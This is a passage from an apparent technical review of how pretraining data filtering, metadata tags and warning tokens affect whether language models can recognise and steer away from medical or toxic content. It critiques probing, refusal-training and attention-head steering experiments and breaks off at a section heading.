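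*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found the same ordering in models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, trained from scratch on the same medical task. It measured each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions, which is higher when the model assigns those answers a lower probability. At the largest size, document filtering raised this loss by 1.27 and token removal raised it by 3.04. The loss on biology questions also rose, by 0.44 and 1.01 respectively, so token removal may damage neighbouring subjects more than the exam scores suggest.

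### Separating medical from non-medical tokens

Rathi and Radford fitted a linear probe to each model to classify individual tokens as medical or not. They used 2.05 million labelled tokens from academic papers and web pages, and tried the probe at every layer. Probes on the filtered models did only marginally worse than those on the unfiltered model. The gap was largest for small models trained with token filtering, but it closed as the models grew. They show these results in a chart and do not tabulate the scores.

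To find a good base for the filter's classifier, the team pretrained one pair of small models on FineWeb-Edu alone and another on an equal mix of FineWeb-Edu and PubMed, an archive of biomedical papers. They fitted the same kind of medical-token probe to both pairs and scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are medical with the share of medical tokens that the probe finds.

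| Models under the probe | F1, papers and web pages | F1, web pages only |
|---|---|---|
| Two of 61 million parameters, FineWeb-Edu only | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Two of 61 million parameters, half PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Two of 113 million parameters, half PubMed | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Two of 224 million parameters, half PubMed | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Making half of the pretraining text biomedical raised one score by 0.004 and lowered the other by 0.003. Doubling the models' size had a larger effect. Rathi and Radford count the PubMed step as a small improvement, but the web-page score doesn't support that. The comparison starts from models already trained on plenty of medical text, so it can't show what happens when there is almost none. It does suggest that adding text about a domain soon stops improving a probe for the domain as a whole.

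A probe could also score well on this task even if the model had never learned what medical words have in common. Many medical tokens are medical wherever they occur, and the residual stream starts out as a vector that identifies the token, so the probe could just learn a list of words such as "catheter" and "thrombus". Such a list is easier to store in a wider model. A hyperplane in $d$ dimensions can typically separate about $2d$ randomly placed points, whatever their labels, which is roughly 900 points for the smallest model (448 dimensions) and 4,100 for the largest (2,048 dimensions). The gap might therefore close with scale partly because the probe has more room to memorise words.

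Fitting the same probe to untrained models of each width would show how much of the score comes from word identity. The paper doesn't describe such a control. The probe's texts also came from very different sources, including PubMed, physics papers and old books from Project Gutenberg, so style could help separate the two classes. Because a medical paper contains plenty of non-medical tokens, labelling individual tokens reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

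### Telling neurology from infectious disease

Distinguishing topics within the filtered domain is harder. Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell apart neurology and infectious-disease papers from medRxiv, a site for medical preprints. Probes on token-filtered models did substantially worse than probes on the unfiltered model, but the two were roughly equal when the probe only had to separate either field from non-medical text.

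The two results are compatible because they depend on different directions in the activations. Suppose that medical text differs from other text by 3 along one axis, that neurology differs from infectious disease by 2 along another, and that the noise along each axis has a standard deviation of 1. The best probe for medicine is then right 93% of the time, and the best probe for telling the two branches apart is right 84% of the time. If filtering shrinks the second difference from 2 to 0.4 but doesn't change the first, the medicine probe still scores 93%, while the branch probe drops to 58%. A researcher who tested only the medicine probe would see no effect from filtering.

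Probes distinguished the two branches better in the document-filtered models than in the token-filtered models. Document filtering leaves many medical words in other pages, and those words may be enough for a model to learn that "seizure" belongs with "cortex" and "infection" with "outbreak". Li and colleagues' comparison of Olmo models with and without 4chan also concerned whole documents. The neurology result therefore doesn't support a general claim about filtered models.

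It also comes only from 61-million-parameter models. The gap between medical and non-medical tokens closed with scale, and this gap might too. But the test may understate the damage, because the team didn't count public health and epidemiology as medicine. Infectious-disease papers discuss both at length, so a filtered model could have learned some of the relevant vocabulary from text the filter kept.

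Protein models provide some evidence that filtering affects probes more in larger models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the data. They fitted linear probes to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. On viral proteins, the probes' precision was lower in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones, by 1.58 percentage points at 150 million parameters, 1.70 at 650 million and 2.80 at 3 billion. On non-viral proteins, it was slightly higher in the filtered models at the two larger sizes.

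This task resembles the neurology test because the probe has to recover structure inside the filtered domain, and here the loss grew with model size. But the analogy is loose, because the probes used the models' attention weights instead of their activation vectors, and which parts of a folded protein touch is a different kind of property from a paper's topic.

### Teaching filtered models to refuse medical questions

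A developer might want a filtered model to decline questions about the subject removed from its training data instead of inventing answers. If that subject is medicine, the model must treat medical questions differently from others. Rathi and Radford tested this on their 1.8-billion-parameter models after training them to hold conversations. They fine-tuned each model to refuse health questions from the HealthSearchQA dataset and answer ordinary requests from Alpaca, a general dataset. They then measured refusals on held-out questions and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

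The token-removal model refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The loss-masking model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model learned to distinguish the two kinds of request poorly, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

This failure shows that a developer can learn little about behaviour from the domain probe. The document-filtered models separated medical tokens nearly as well as the unfiltered model did, so the information was available for fine-tuning. The form of the refusal may explain part of the failure. When the team trained the models to output a single special token instead of a refusal sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and lagged only slightly on medical ones. The token-removal model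 still did best by a wide margin.

An unfiltered model has a fluent answer to most health questions, which fine-tuning has to override. Fine-tuning has little to override in the token-removal model, so the same amount may change its behaviour more. This could explain the token-removal model's advantage even if it does not recognise medicine more clearly. Comparing domain probes on the three filtered models just before refusal training, on the same HealthSearchQA questions, would help separate the two explanations.

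### Unfamiliar words and familiar words in unfamiliar uses

These results seem to conflict with Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering out toxic text makes models worse at identifying it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) raises the broader question of why filtering seems to protect durably against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise reports that filtering appears more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the differences between categories of harm as an open question.

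Rathi and Radford argue that filtered models can recognise medical text more easily than toxic text. A model filtered for medicine has rarely or never trained on words like "thrombus", so it only has to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A model filtered for toxicity has trained on nearly all the words in a toxic post, but in other contexts. "People like you don't belong here" contains no unusual words, so to recognise it as hostile, the model has to detect that familiar words are being used in an unfamiliar way.

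Research on vocabulary suggests why a linear probe would easily find unfamiliar tokens. Training lowers the output score of every token that isn't the correct next one, so it pushes the output vectors of tokens that are almost never correct in similar ways. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) uses this to detect under-trained tokens, whose output vectors should point in a similar direction. Some models use a single matrix for both input and output vectors, and in those the shared direction would be present as soon as the model reads the token. Rathi and Radford's models appear to use a single matrix, since a second would add about 45 million parameters to a model with only 61 million in total.

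This mechanism also fits the order of the refusal results for the two token-level methods. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the context throughout training, so they become familiar as inputs. The model trained with token removal, to which these tokens stay unfamiliar, learned to refuse most selectively. The neurology result is consistent with the mechanism too, because a model that represents both "seizure" and "malaria" only as unfamiliar has no basis for telling them apart.

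But the explanation accounts poorly for document filtering. The model trained that way refused ordinary requests, although medical words remain in thousands of the surviving pages, so they should be fairly familiar and the model should behave much like the unfiltered one. Many medical tokens also still get substantial training after token removal, because "virus" occurs in articles about computer security, long drug names break into fragments that occur in other words, and the classifier makes mistakes.

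The medicine and toxicity results may also conflict less than the paper implies. In the Olmo comparison, the probes differed by about one percentage point, and Rathi and Radford describe their own filtered models as "only marginally worse." Longpre and colleagues found the large drop in toxicity detection by fine-tuning whole models and testing them on adversarial examples. Some of the contrast could therefore come from comparing easy probe tasks with a hard fine-tuning task.

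Another possible reading is that filtering makes a model worse at telling the parts of a domain apart, but not necessarily at recognising the domain. Hostile and friendly statements about an ethnic group share a subject and most of their vocabulary, so separating them is more like telling neurology from infectious disease than telling medicine from everything else. A toxicity filter would then make a model worse at telling a threat from a joke on an abusive forum, but might not make it worse at recognising that a post comes from that forum.

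Researchers could check much of this on existing models. If the domain probe relies on familiarity, its accuracy in token-removal models should fall on words with a common everyday meaning, such as "cold", "shock" and "discharge", and stay high on words like "thrombus". The probe should also give false alarms on non-medical text that the model has rarely seen, such as recipes in Welsh. If it doesn't, the model has learned something more specific about medical text than that it is unfamiliar.

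A direct test for toxicity would need new models. Researchers could apply token removal to toxic passages, then probe separately for slurs and for hostile statements made only of ordinary words. If Rathi and Radford's explanation is right, the filtered model should match an unfiltered one on slurs but do worse on the hostile statements. If it did worse by the same amount on both, the difference between medicine and toxicity would need another explanation.

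## Does training with tags strengthen or weaken a model's own recognition of flagged text?

A tagged model trains on the flagged text that filtering removes, so it gets many examples of such text. But a tag already identifies each example, so the model may not need to learn to recognise the text itself. Researchers have tested this directly only with artificial languages. In those tests, tags made recognition worse when the model had only five tokens of text, but the difference had largely disappeared by 50 to 100 tokens. On natural text, probes have worked better on tagged models than on models trained without tags, although no study isolates the effect of a toxicity tag.

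### Two opposite predictions

Tags could strengthen recognition by connecting texts that have little else in common. A racist joke and a death threat share few words, but if both carry the same tag, the model can learn them as examples of one category. Gao and colleagues' work on web addresses gives this idea some support. They also trained with hashed addresses, which have no readable meaning, and concluded that such markers mainly serve to group documents from the same source.

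A tagged model also learns enough to classify a text, at least in principle. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a text $x$ is flagged:

$$\frac{p(\text{flagged} \mid x)}{p(\text{unflagged} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{flagged tag})}{p(x \mid \text{unflagged tag})} \times \frac{p(\text{flagged})}{p(\text{unflagged})}.$$

A researcher could run the model on the text twice, once with each marker, and take the ratio of the probabilities it assigns to the text. But a linear probe uses the activations from a single run without a marker, and the model may not compute this ratio during that run.

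The opposite prediction comes from Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, who argue that a tag can spare the model the work of inferring the label. Let $q_t$ be the probability that a text is flagged, judging only by its tokens before position $t$. The next token then has probability

$$q_t\, p(x_t \mid \text{flagged}, x_{<t}) + (1 - q_t)\, p(x_t \mid \text{unflagged}, x_{<t}).$$

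The two conditional probabilities describe how flagged and unflagged texts continue. An untagged model needs both of them and $q_t$ to predict well. If a tag supplies the label, the model needs only the conditional probability for that label, and training no longer rewards it for estimating $q_t$. Developers use tags partly because they make the next token easier to predict. *Step 3.5 Flash* adds a line of metadata to reduce uncertainty about the coming text.

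For example, suppose 10% of texts are flagged, so the odds that a text is flagged start at 1 to 9. Suppose also that certain cue words are each three times as likely in flagged text as in unflagged text. If the cues are independent within each kind of text, each cue word that appears triples the odds. Finally, suppose, as in the earlier example of next-token prediction, that an insult follows half the time in flagged text and 2% of the time in unflagged text.

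| Cue words so far | Probability that the text is flagged | Best prediction of an insult without a tag | Best prediction with the toxic tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 14% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 26% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 38% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 45% | 50% |

An untagged model has to track the cue words to make the predictions in the third column, so a probe should be able to find a running estimate of the label in its activations. A model that always has the tag can predict insults perfectly without using the cue words.

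This argument shows only that a tagged model can do without the estimate. It may form one anyway, because developers usually leave some text untagged, and the model needs the estimate there. A toxicity tag also omits many details that help predict the next word, such as which group a post attacks and whether it is a joke or a threat. The model still has to infer those details from the words, and a probe might be able to detect toxicity from those inferences.

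### Thirty-two artificial grammars

Higuchi and colleagues offered the argument to explain results from artificial text whose hidden labels they controlled. Each string starts as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, a set of rules replaces every symbol with two or three others, so a finished string has between 32 and 243 symbols. Each round has two possible rule sets, and one is chosen at random for the whole string, which gives 32 possible combinations. These choices shape the string without appearing in it, much like the source or tone of a real document.

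The team put five slots in front of every string. For the baseline model, all five slots held a mask token, which carries no information. For the other models, the first one, three or five slots held the true labels in half the training strings, and all five held masks in the rest. The number of labels is the tag's depth. Each model was a 12-layer transformer with 12 attention heads per layer and a hidden size of 768. The team computed the loss only on the string and its end marker, so no model was trained to predict the labels.

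They then tested how well linear probes could recover the labels when the slots held only masks. For each test, they averaged activations over five consecutive tokens and trained one classifier per label on 7,000 strings. They evaluated the classifiers on another 1,500 strings and counted a result as correct only if every label up to a given round was right. Guessing would therefore succeed 50% of the time for the first label and about 3% of the time for all five.

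At the first five tokens, probes on the models trained with three or five labels scored around chance, well below probes on the baseline. At 50 or 100 tokens, the gap had largely disappeared. The team plotted these accuracies but didn't tabulate them, and found similar trends in layers 1, 5, 8 and 12. The results fit the argument that training with tags weakens recognition, since probes on the tag-trained models scored much lower only when the text contained few clues.

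A model trained with three labels still had to infer the fourth and fifth, so if the argument is right, a probe should recover those two as well as it does in the baseline. But under the scoring rule, a mistake on any of the first three makes the whole answer wrong, so the scores can't show whether this happened. Separate accuracies for each label would test the argument more precisely.

The gap may also be partly due to the tagged models having fewer untagged training examples. The baseline had to infer the labels in every training string, while the tagged models had to do so in only half of them. A second baseline trained on half as many strings would separate this effect from that of the tags themselves, but Higuchi and colleagues don't report one.

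### Completing a string from five symbols

The team also tested whether weak recognition affects what the models write. They gave each model the start of a string and had it generate the rest. The scores below are the shares of completed strings that the grammar could have produced.

| Labels in the tag | 1-symbol prompt | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
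| 0 | 0.000 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

When the prompt contained five symbols, the baseline usually completed the string correctly, while the model trained with all five labels never did. With ten symbols, the model trained with three labels did better than the baseline. Higuchi and colleagues argue that a tagged model learns each grammar more easily, so it does better once the prompt is long enough to identify the grammar.

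Higuchi and colleagues' measurements of prediction loss complicate this account. When the slots held masks, the four models' losses on the next symbol never differed by more than 0.0005 at any of the five positions measured, including the sixth symbol. The formula implies that a model with a poor estimate of the label should predict worse wherever the label matters. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that a tagged model's better knowledge of each grammar makes up for its worse estimate of the label. But the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly at all five positions, which seems unlikely.

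The tagged models may infer the label later than the baseline does. If the label has little effect on the next few symbols, a model can infer it after seeing more of the string without increasing its loss. The baseline may start inferring it earlier because later positions can reuse the result. The models would then have equal losses throughout, and the gap in probe accuracy would close as the string grew, as it did.

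That still doesn't explain the ungrammatical completions. If two models predict every symbol equally well and sample from their predictions, they should write grammatical strings at similar rates. The team don't specify how their models chose symbols. If each model always picked its most likely symbol, it would produce only one completion per prompt, and a few bad completions could account for a very low score. The first column suggests the models did this, because even the baseline scored exactly zero with a one-symbol prompt. The fall from 0.810 to zero may therefore exaggerate how much the tagged models had lost.

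The grammar check is also loose because it pools the rules from both sets in each round. A completion can pass even if it mixes rules that never occur together in training, so a high score doesn't establish that the model identified the right combination. The probes test recognition of the labels more directly.

### Better probes on natural text

*Beyond URLs* found the opposite pattern on web pages. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, giving each model the page's URL, a score for educational quality, or a domain label for topic and format. The scores and labels came in coarse and fine versions. Some models saw the metadata before the document and others after it, and every model trained without it 10% of the time.

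The team then probed the models for three properties:

- **Quality.** They sampled 15,000 web pages, divided equally among three levels of educational quality.
- **Topic.** They sampled 20,000 web pages, divided equally among 20 topics.
- **Authorship.** They used 2,157 articles from the *Guardian* by 13 writers, as a measure of how well the model captures writing style.

The researchers took activations at the 100th token, or at the last token of shorter documents. Models trained with metadata in front of the text received an empty pair of markers, so the probe couldn't read the answer from a tag. The model trained without metadata had the lowest accuracy on all three tasks at the intermediate layer they compared. Models trained with addresses or fine quality scores did best on quality, and models trained with addresses or fine domain labels did best on authorship. The ranking on topic was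 less consistent.

These models may give better probe results simply because they are more capable overall. The model with addresses in front averaged 47.7% on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for the standard model, and it reached the standard model's final score with 40% less training text. In another model family, probes were also more accurate on the larger model than on the smaller one, so probe scores rise with general ability.

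However, general ability doesn't explain all of the improvement. Putting coarse quality scores or coarse domain labels in front didn't improve the benchmark average, which stayed at 46.6% and 46.7%, but probes for topic worked better on those models than on the standard one. This suggests that tags can make a property easier to detect with a probe even when they don't make the model more capable.

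The same experiments show that a model can pick up differences in quality without labels. The researchers put the same five new tokens in front of 90% of the training documents, so the tokens carried no information about the document. After training, the model's pattern of attention to these tokens still varied with document quality. For instance, it attended much less to the fourth token in high-quality documents. The researchers found no such clear separation for topic or format.

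### Reasons for the disagreement

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could affect recognition.

| | Higuchi and colleagues | *Beyond URLs* |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Artificial strings | Educational web pages |
| Tag | One, three or five exact labels | Address, quality score or domain |
| Position of the tag | Before the text | Before or after the text |
| Share of text without a tag | 50% | 10% |
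| Text available to the probe | 5 to 100 tokens | Up to 100 tokens |
| Probe | Linear | Three-layer neural network |
| Tagged models compared with untagged | Worse at 5 tokens, similar by 50 to 100 | Better |

Text length explains much of the conflict. Higuchi and colleagues found little difference between tagged and untagged models by 100 tokens, the length at which the *Beyond URLs* team took their measurements. The web models might also have trouble with short texts, but nobody has probed them at five or ten tokens. Length can explain why the tagged web models didn't do worse than the standard one, but not why they did better.

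If models need untagged text to practise inferring the label, those that had it only 10% of the time should have suffered more than those that had it half the time, but the results went the other way. The absolute amount of untagged text may matter more than its share. The web models trained on about 100 billion tokens, so even a tenth of that gave them about 10 billion tokens of practice.

The tags also differ in how much information they carry. Each of the five grammar labels is a fair choice between two options and carries one bit, so together they carry five. A toxicity tag that applies to 10% of texts carries about 0.47 bits on average. The model trained with a single label is therefore the closest artificial case. It completed 80.2% of strings correctly from five symbols, almost the same as the baseline's 81.0%, although its results varied more between runs. The failures at five symbols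 came from tags that carried far more information than a toxicity tag does.

The web results are limited evidence about linear separability because the probe was a three-layer network, which may find information that a linear probe can't. The tagged web models evidently contained more accessible information about quality, topic and style, but a linear probe might have improved by less, or not at all. The researchers could easily check this by fitting linear probes to the activations they already have.

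Position matters because *Beyond URLs* excluded metadata from the loss when it came before the text, but trained the model to predict it when it came after. A model that must produce a quality score after reading a page has to work out the page's quality, so the argument that tags spare it this work doesn't apply. However, topic probes worked less well on the model trained to predict fine quality scores than on the one trained to predict coarse scores, especially in the early layers. The researchers suspect that the fine scores made the model specialise too much in predicting quality.

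### Warning tokens inside unsafe text

The warning token that Maini and colleagues scattered through unsafe text combines features of both positions, because the model both reads it and has to predict it. With warnings at about 5% of positions, and none so far in the passage, the right probability for the token is roughly

$$p(\text{warning} \mid x_{<t}) \approx 0.05 \times p(\text{unsafe} \mid x_{<t}).$$

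The second factor is the estimate that a tag at the start makes unnecessary, so this scheme should strengthen recognition.

Training the model to predict warnings should also make unsafe text linearly separable near the end of the network. The warning token's output vector acts on the final activations much as a probe's weights do, so this training builds something like a linear probe for unsafe text into the model's last layer.

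Most of this practice comes early in a passage, because the first warning shows that the passage is unsafe and the model no longer has to infer this from the text. If each position has a 5% chance of a warning, the first one appears after about 20 tokens on average, and about 5% of unsafe passages reach 60 tokens without one.

Maini and colleagues hoped the tag would help the model form distinct internal representations of safe and unsafe inputs, but the results they report concern its outputs. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, a model pretrained with the tag complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for a model trained with the tag only during instruction tuning. The team also tried inserting the tag at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest compliance rate.

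The SafeBeam decoding method gives indirect evidence that the tag improved recognition. At each step, it compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning token. This can work only if the model gives that token a higher probability after unsafe text than after safe text. But a low rate of compliance doesn't measure how cleanly the activations separate the two kinds of text, and any improvement may also come from the rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons in the models' training data.

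### Missing tags as evidence

When tested without tags, a model trained under this scheme might judge a toxic post to be safer than its words justify. Safe text never contains the warning token, so the token's absence is evidence that a passage is safe. An unsafe passage has about a 1 in 22 chance (0.95⁶⁰) of going 60 tokens without a warning. After 60 tokens with no warning, a model that has learned this pattern should therefore lower its odds that the passage is unsafe by a factor of 22, which nearly cancels the effect of three cue words that each triple those odds.

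Higuchi and colleagues avoided this problem by masking labels at random, regardless of their value. Most toxicity schemes don't mask labels at random. Prabhumoye and colleagues put a label in front of 90% of toxic samples and 90% of clearly non-toxic ones, but left every sample in between unlabelled. Toxic samples make up 4.14% of their corpus but only about 0.6% of the unlabelled text. If each cue word tripled the odds that a text is toxic, a model starting from 4.14% would need three cue words to consider the text more likely toxic than not, while a model starting from 0.6% would need five.

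Despite this, the tagged models did slightly better at related classification tasks. Prabhumoye and colleagues gave their models 32 labelled examples and asked them to judge new texts without the toxicity tags. The models had to detect offensive language, intentional insults and lewd language, and decide whether a text targets a group or an individual. The models trained with written labels improved on the untagged models' average AUC by 1.3%, while the filtered models did about as well as the untagged ones.

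This rare comparison of all three kinds of model on recognition measures their answers, not their activations. Both the written labels and the test attach a verdict in words to a piece of text, so the tagged models may have become better at answering such questions without representing toxicity more clearly. The 32 examples also show the model what kind of label the researchers want, which a probe on a single post does not. Randomly deleting labels from every kind of sample would remove the problem with missing tags and show whether the gain grows.

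### Linear probes on tagged and filtered models

Sam and colleagues come closest to a direct probe comparison. They introduced Maini's safety data to a 1.7-billion-parameter model at the start of training, after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens, or not at all. Until that point, the model trained only on text that had passed a safety filter, so the version that never received the safety data is a filtered model. They ran one series with warning tokens and another with only the rewritten passages and refusals.

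For each model, they trained the final-layer probe on last-token activations from 500 safe and 500 unsafe web documents. Without warning tokens, introducing the safety data earlier made the two kinds of document slightly easier to separate. The effect was larger with warning tokens, and the model trained with them from the beginning had the highest AUC, though they plotted the scores without listing them. They found similar but weaker separation in the first and thirteenth layers, so the improvement isn't confined to the layer that directly predicts the warning token.

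The comparison with the filtered model can't isolate the tag's effect, because the model with the highest AUC was trained on warning tokens, rewritten harmful text and refusals, while the filtered model was trained on none of these. Rewritten text that explains why something is dangerous could help a model separate safe from unsafe documents even without a tag. Introducing safety data earlier also means training on more of it in total, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge.

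Comparing the two series at the same starting point comes closer to isolating the effect of the tags, because both series trained on rewritten passages and refusals. But Sam and colleagues don't make clear whether the models without warning tokens also trained on the original unsafe passages. If only the tagged models did, the larger gain could come from exposure to unsafe text. That would resemble the difference Li and colleagues found between Olmo models trained with and without untagged 4chan posts.

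The description of the probes doesn't mention whether the test documents contained warning tokens, which would have made the unsafe ones trivially easy to identify. The error bars cover five repetitions, probably of only the probe fitting, since each pretraining run took 32 high-end processors about a week. If so, the error bars don't show how much the AUC would change if the team trained the same model again.

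As of October 2026, no published study appears to compare linear probes on tagged and filtered models that differ only in how the developers handled the flagged text. A clean comparison would need four models trained on the same unflagged text. The first would see only that text. The other three would also train on the same flagged passages, either without a tag, with a tag at the start that the model never has to predict, or with warning tokens that it does have to predict. Researchers could then probe all four on unmarked posts cut to 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 tokens. If a tag at the start spares the model the work of recognizing toxicity itself, probes on that model should be less accurate on the shortest posts than probes on the untagged model. Probes on the model trained to predict warnings should not show this deficit.

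## Does pretraining on toxic text make toxicity easier to steer away?

Probes detected toxicity slightly better in the Olmo model trained with 4chan posts than in the clean model, which was trained only on C4. Li and colleagues next tested whether toxic output was also easier to suppress in models trained on toxic text. Without steering, a model with 10% 4chan text in its pretraining data wrote more toxic text than the clean model, but it wrote less when both were lightly steered. The size of this advantage depends on the test prompts and on how much damage to the model's ordinary language one accepts. The clean model is again used as a proxy for a filtered one, and tagged models appear only as unsteered baselines.

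### Steering thirty attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed ITI to make language models more truthful. It raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a benchmark of common misconceptions. To reduce toxicity instead, researchers take these steps:

1. They fit a toxicity probe to each attention head, as in the probing experiments, and rank the heads by accuracy.
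2. They keep only the most accurate heads. In Olmo, the team kept 30 of 384.
3. For each of these heads, they choose a direction $\theta_h$ of length 1 that points towards toxicity. It can be the probe's weight vector or the difference between the toxic and non-toxic averages. The Olmo paper doesn't specify which one the team used.
4. They measure the standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the head's outputs along that direction.
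5. At every new token, they shift the head's output $z_h$ away from toxicity:

$$z_h \leftarrow z_h - \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h.$$

The strength $\alpha$ was 4 for weak steering, 8 for medium and 12 for strong. ITI adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token, whether or not the model is about to write something toxic.

These are large shifts. Suppose toxic and non-toxic texts are equally common and a head's outputs for each are normally distributed along its direction. If the probe is right 80% of the time, the two averages are about 1.3 standard deviations apart, so even weak steering moves the output three times that distance. At 55% accuracy, the averages are 0.25 standard deviations apart, and weak steering moves the output 16 times that distance. Steering a head with an inaccurate probe therefore causes a lot of disturbance but changes toxicity little.

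A few very accurate heads therefore matter more than a higher average. If the best 30 heads each improved by 5 percentage points and the others stayed the same, the average over all 384 would rise by only 0.4 points, but every head ITI uses would be more accurate.

Even when the probe on an attention head is accurate, the head may represent part of a concept outside the direction that ITI shifts. In the truthfulness experiments in *Inference-Time Intervention*, a second probe orthogonal to the first still did better than chance.

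### Toxicity and loss at each strength

Li and colleagues gave their models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished texts designed to draw toxic completions from GPT-2. The Perspective API scored the output from 0 to 100. They measured damage to general ability using each model's next-token loss on ordinary web text. A rise of 0.1 means the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on average. Lower numbers are better in every column.

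| Pretraining data | Control during generation | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
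| 10% toxic | Prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| Tagged with scores (MEDA) | Benign label | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 |
| Tagged with written labels (INST) | Benign label | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |

Without steering, toxicity on ToxiGen rose as the share of 4chan text in the pretraining data grew from 0 to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached 10%, then rose, but stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan text. This pattern held at all three steering strengths. One possible reason for the rise after 10% is that more 4chan text does little to sharpen a toxicity direction that is already clear, but still makes the unsteered model more toxic, so steering has more to remove.

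Suppressing what the 10% model learned from 4chan can't fully explain its low scores. All the mixtures contain the same C4 text, so a model that stopped imitating 4chan should be about as toxic as the clean model, which scored 41.40 on ToxiGen. With weak steering, the 10% model scored 16.25.

### Equal cost instead of equal strength

At equal steering strength, the 10% model has the lower toxicity score in every comparison. But strong steering raised its loss to 3.23, while the clean model's rose only to 2.88. A model can also get a low toxicity score by writing garbled text, so a fair comparison should match the models on how much steering damages them. *GAPS* (2026), which introduces a way to steer only some dimensions of an activation, addresses the same problem by comparing steering methods at matched toxicity and checking how much each one lowers general ability.

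The 10% model with weak steering did better on all three measures than the clean model with medium steering. Its ToxiGen score was 16.25, compared with 28.31 for the clean model, and its loss was 2.65, compared with 2.72. The difference on RealToxicityPrompts was small, with scores of 20.09 for the 10% model and 20.41 for the clean model.

With heavier steering, the 10% model did better on only one of the two sets of prompts. Medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the clean model led to similar losses, 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 10% model scored 8.19 on ToxiGen against the clean model's 19.82, but it was slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.28 against 13.33. If the scores are percentages of toxic completions, the RealToxicityPrompts gap is about one standard error with 3,000 prompts, so the models are best regarded as tied on that set.

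Drawing straight lines between the published results gives a rough comparison at exactly equal loss:

| Loss | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| 2.88 | 19.8 | 7.8 | 13.3 | 13.7 |

Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that toxic pretraining data gives a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving general ability. Their ToxiGen results support this, with the 10% model leading by at least 12 points throughout the range of losses that both steered models cover. On RealToxicityPrompts, its lead shrinks from about 4 points to nothing, so those results support the claim only for light steering.

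RealToxicityPrompts may also be the fairer test. The team picked the 10% mixture because it had the lowest steered toxicity on ToxiGen, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. They also fitted their attention-head probes to ToxiGen texts and probably took the steering directions from the same probes, which would make the directions suit ToxiGen prompts particularly well. Testing on new prompts about demographic groups, written by people instead of a language model, would show how much of the 12-point lead remains.

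### Side effects as evidence about entanglement

If toxic data makes the toxicity direction overlap less with other features, steering along it should do less damage. Consistent with this, weak steering raised the loss of both models by 0.03 but lowered ToxiGen toxicity by 33 points in the 10% model and only 5 in the clean one.

Medium and strong steering raised the 10% model's loss by 0.23 and 0.61, about twice the clean model's increases of 0.12 and 0.28. The larger increases could mean more entanglement, but they could also come from larger shifts, because ITI multiplies the steering strength by each head's standard deviation. If toxic pretraining spreads a head's outputs further apart, strength 8 moves them further in the 10% model than in the clean one. Li and colleagues don't report the standard deviations, so their steering results can't show whether entanglement fell. Shifting both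 models by the same absolute distance and measuring the loss would be a better test.

Some of the damage may also come from steering when there is nothing to suppress. *GAPS* compares methods that steer only when the context requires it. At matched toxicity, two earlier conditional methods preserved fluency better than constant steering. The paper's own method also preserved general knowledge better in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, though it made little difference in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With conditional steering, the clean and 10% Olmo models might compare quite differently, since much of the loss the team measured could be avoidable.

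### Prompts and tags

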